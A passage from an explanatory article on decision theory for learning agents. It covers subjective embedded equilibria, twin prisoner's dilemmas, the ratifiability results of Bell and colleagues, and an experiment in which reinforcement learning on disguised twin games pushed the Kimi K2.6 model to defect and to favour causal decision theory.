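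*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces this with a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including any link it sees between its actions and those of other agents. Those beliefs must also give the correct probabilities for what actually happens. In an infinitely repeated game where players see one another's moves and know their own payoffs, agents that satisfy the assumptions above eventually come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, with probability as close to one as we like. If they all start with the same beliefs, they also approach a stricter equilibrium in which they agree about what would follow a deviation.

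Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this kind if each player believes that if it defected, the other would too. Neither player ever defects, so nothing contradicts this belief. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and which one the players reach depends on their prior.

The paper illustrates this with two copies that play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation. They don't know that they are copies. Each gives a prior probability α to the other player being an exact copy and 1 − α to its having an unrelated policy. Let d_k be the prior probability that a policy defects in all of the first k rounds against a player who also defects. Two copies produce k rounds of mutual defection with probability d_k, and two unrelated players with probability d_k². After such a run, each agent's probability that the other is a copy is therefore

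α / (α + (1 − α) · d_k).

With these payoffs, an evidential agent cooperates if its cooperation raises the probability of the other's cooperation by more than 1/2. Here, this increase equals the probability that the two agents are copies. So they start cooperating as soon as the formula gives more than 1/2, and they never stop.

Suppose a quarter of the prior is on policies that never stop defecting against a defector, and half of the remaining policies stop in each round. Then d_k = ¼ + ¾ · (½)^k, and the results are:

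| Prior probability of a copy | Probability of a copy during mutual defection | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 at the start | Cooperate from the first round |
| 0.3 | 0.30, 0.41, 0.49, then 0.55 | Defect three times, then cooperate |
| 0.1 | Rises towards 0.31 | Always defect |

In the last row, the two agents make the same move in every round forever but never become confident that they are copies. Two unrelated players who always defect would produce the same record.

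The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a large α, because a universe with two copies of one program takes about half as long to describe as one with two different programs of similar size. But this compares the copy with only one alternative program. If a program takes n bits to describe, there are about 2ⁿ alternatives of that length, and their combined weight may be comparable to the copy's. The paper proves that a universal prior always makes an agent's policy some evidence about its environment, but this evidence may be weaker than the game requires.

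All the policies in the example are deterministic, which also helps the copies cooperate. Suppose instead that the agents think each player might occasionally slip, independently of the other. After a long run of cooperation, an agent that imagines itself defecting could explain this either by a shared rule that makes both players defect in this round or by a slip of its own. Only the shared rule would be evidence that the copy defects too, so the agent keeps cooperating only if that explanation is more probable than a slip.

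Agents can also cooperate without evidential reasoning. The paper gives a causal version of the example, in which each agent assigns probability α to living in a world that copies its move. The threshold for cooperation is the same, but these agents believe that their cooperation causes the other's. In general environments, causal and evidential agents can reach exactly the same subjective equilibria. The researchers prefer the evidential account because the causal belief is false and hard to justify in advance.

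### Correct forecasts and bad policies

Agents with accurate forecasts can still follow a bad policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that in environments where agents must also learn their payoffs, every combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Each agent only has to believe that any departure from its policy would be a disaster. Like the islander, it then never departs, so it never finds out otherwise. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how well agents do from the fact that they are in such an equilibrium.

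These results are about agents that plan without limit. For agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead and then rely on their self-predictions, the researchers need to assume a version of the off-policy condition that Catt and colleagues used, and the paper shows that this condition fails for universal priors. They don't need this assumption for agents that look further and further ahead, but those agents too approach only what is best by their own beliefs. The researchers suggest that agents will have to explore more actively, and leave the method to future work.

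### Learning from rewards alone

Many learning programs have no model of themselves. Much like AIQI, a value-based reinforcement learner learns to estimate the reward that follows each action, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate while still exploring.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied how such learners behave when the outcome depends directly on their policy as well as their action, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They call these problems Newcomblike decision processes. One of their examples is self-driving cars. If the cars drove carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest, the results might favour careful driving. But if the cars were always careful, other drivers would learn this and cut in front of them more often.

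A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions with the highest estimates. If the policy were not ratifiable, some other action would be better under it, and the learner would eventually notice and switch.

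In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose the learner's policy is to cooperate with probability p. The copy has the same policy but makes its random choice separately.

| Probability of cooperating (p) | Average reward when cooperating | Average reward when defecting | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The learner's average reward is p(2p − 1) + (1 − p)(2p) = p, so the best policy is to cooperate every time. But at any given p, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. The learner therefore defects more often, which lowers p and its average reward. Always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. More generally, Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy as the learner, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use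 them.

This is why such learning leads to the choices CDT would make. Once the policy is fixed, the learner's action is an independent random draw and gives no evidence about the copy, so each action has the same value under EDT as under CDT. To discover the benefits of cooperation, the learner would have to compare policies, but it only compares actions under its current policy.

The result depends on the twins' random choices being independent. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that if the twins shared their randomness and so always made the same move, training would not lead to CDT's choice. Cooperating would then always earn 1 and defecting 0.

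Exploration helped the islander, but it harms the copies. A copy that tries defecting learns that a lone defector does well, which is true but leads both copies to a worse policy. If a learner doesn't explore enough, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions it keeps taking must be equally good. A learner that always cooperated would meet this weaker condition.

Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, but learners may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. This is also the best policy, but a learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value can't follow it. Learners that choose more smoothly also fail in a three-action problem that Bell and colleagues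 constructed, because they move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come close to it.

### Training Kimi to defect

These theorems describe what learners do, not which decision theory they would endorse. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* tests whether what a learner does affects which theory it endorses, using Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

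The experimenters wrote 32 versions of the game. In one, two stallholders choose whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, two writers each compose a haiku, and the payoffs depend on whether the haikus mention a river. The experimenters told Kimi in every prompt that the other player was the same model reading the same text. A lone defector got 10 instead of 2 in some prompts. No prompt used words such as "cooperate", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi recognised the game.

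At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The experimenters scored every answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. With the standard payoffs, if k of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperator's total is (k − 1) − (16 − k) = 2k − 17, while a defector's is 2k. Each defector's score is then 17/15, or about 1.13, higher than each cooperator's, whatever k is. When all 16 answers agree, their scores are equal and nothing is reinforced. After 70 steps the training had converged on defection.

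Kimi's stated opinions changed too:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming CDT as the correct decision theory, in 1,000 answers | 3.4 times as likely after training |
| 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory | 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT, 2 moved the other way |
| "Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma?" | "Yes" rose from 0 of 20 to 18 of 20 |

The 130 questions come from DTBench, a set of decision theory test questions. A net of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched to CDT. Only three of the 24 answers that switched were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors, larger groups or abstract questions, so the change extended beyond that game.

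DTBench also tests whether a model understands decision theory. After the training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of those questions correctly, and any decline was hard to distinguish from chance. This makes it less likely that the training simply damaged the model.

The experiment only compares Kimi before and after training, so it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding defection from the effect of working through these games for 70 steps. A second model, trained on the same prompts but with a reward that favoured cooperation, would help separate them. Kimi's new opinion also depended on the wording of the question. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training. Some readers of the post doubted that a model has one true opinion to report, since it can play many characters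 and may give the answer the user seems to want.

An evidential agent that knew its own probability of cooperating would also defect in this training, so Kimi could have learned to defect without changing its view of EDT. But Kimi also came to favour CDT, which the theorem by Bell and colleagues doesn't predict.

The experimenters designed the training to produce the effect cheaply, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Companies are unlikely to train models on games this similar to the twin prisoner's dilemma, though training with several agents might reward similar behaviour more weakly. Stronger models have so far favoured CDT less. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both chose functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, in 100 out of 100 answers.

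One possible remedy is to teach a model to choose the policy it would want every copy to follow. In this game it would then always cooperate, leaving no defections for training to reinforce. But suppose a lone defector gets 4 instead of 2. A shared policy of cooperating with probability p then has an expected payoff of 3p − 2p², which is highest at p = 3/4, so the best policy includes some defection. Training would reinforce the defection until the model always defected. The experimenters suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers, so that it can follow such a policy without learning to randomise internally.

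Another option is to reward each player with the sum of both payoffs. Cooperating is then worth 1 + p and defecting p, so the same kind of learner moves towards cooperation. Readers of the post also discussed evolution strategies, which make small random changes to a model's weights and favour the versions that score best. If both players share the changed weights, a version that cooperates with probability p scores p on average, so the method favours more cooperative versions. It compares whole policies, as UDT does. One reader expected that it would also train the traveller in the desert to pay his rescuer, although under EDT he should not pay.
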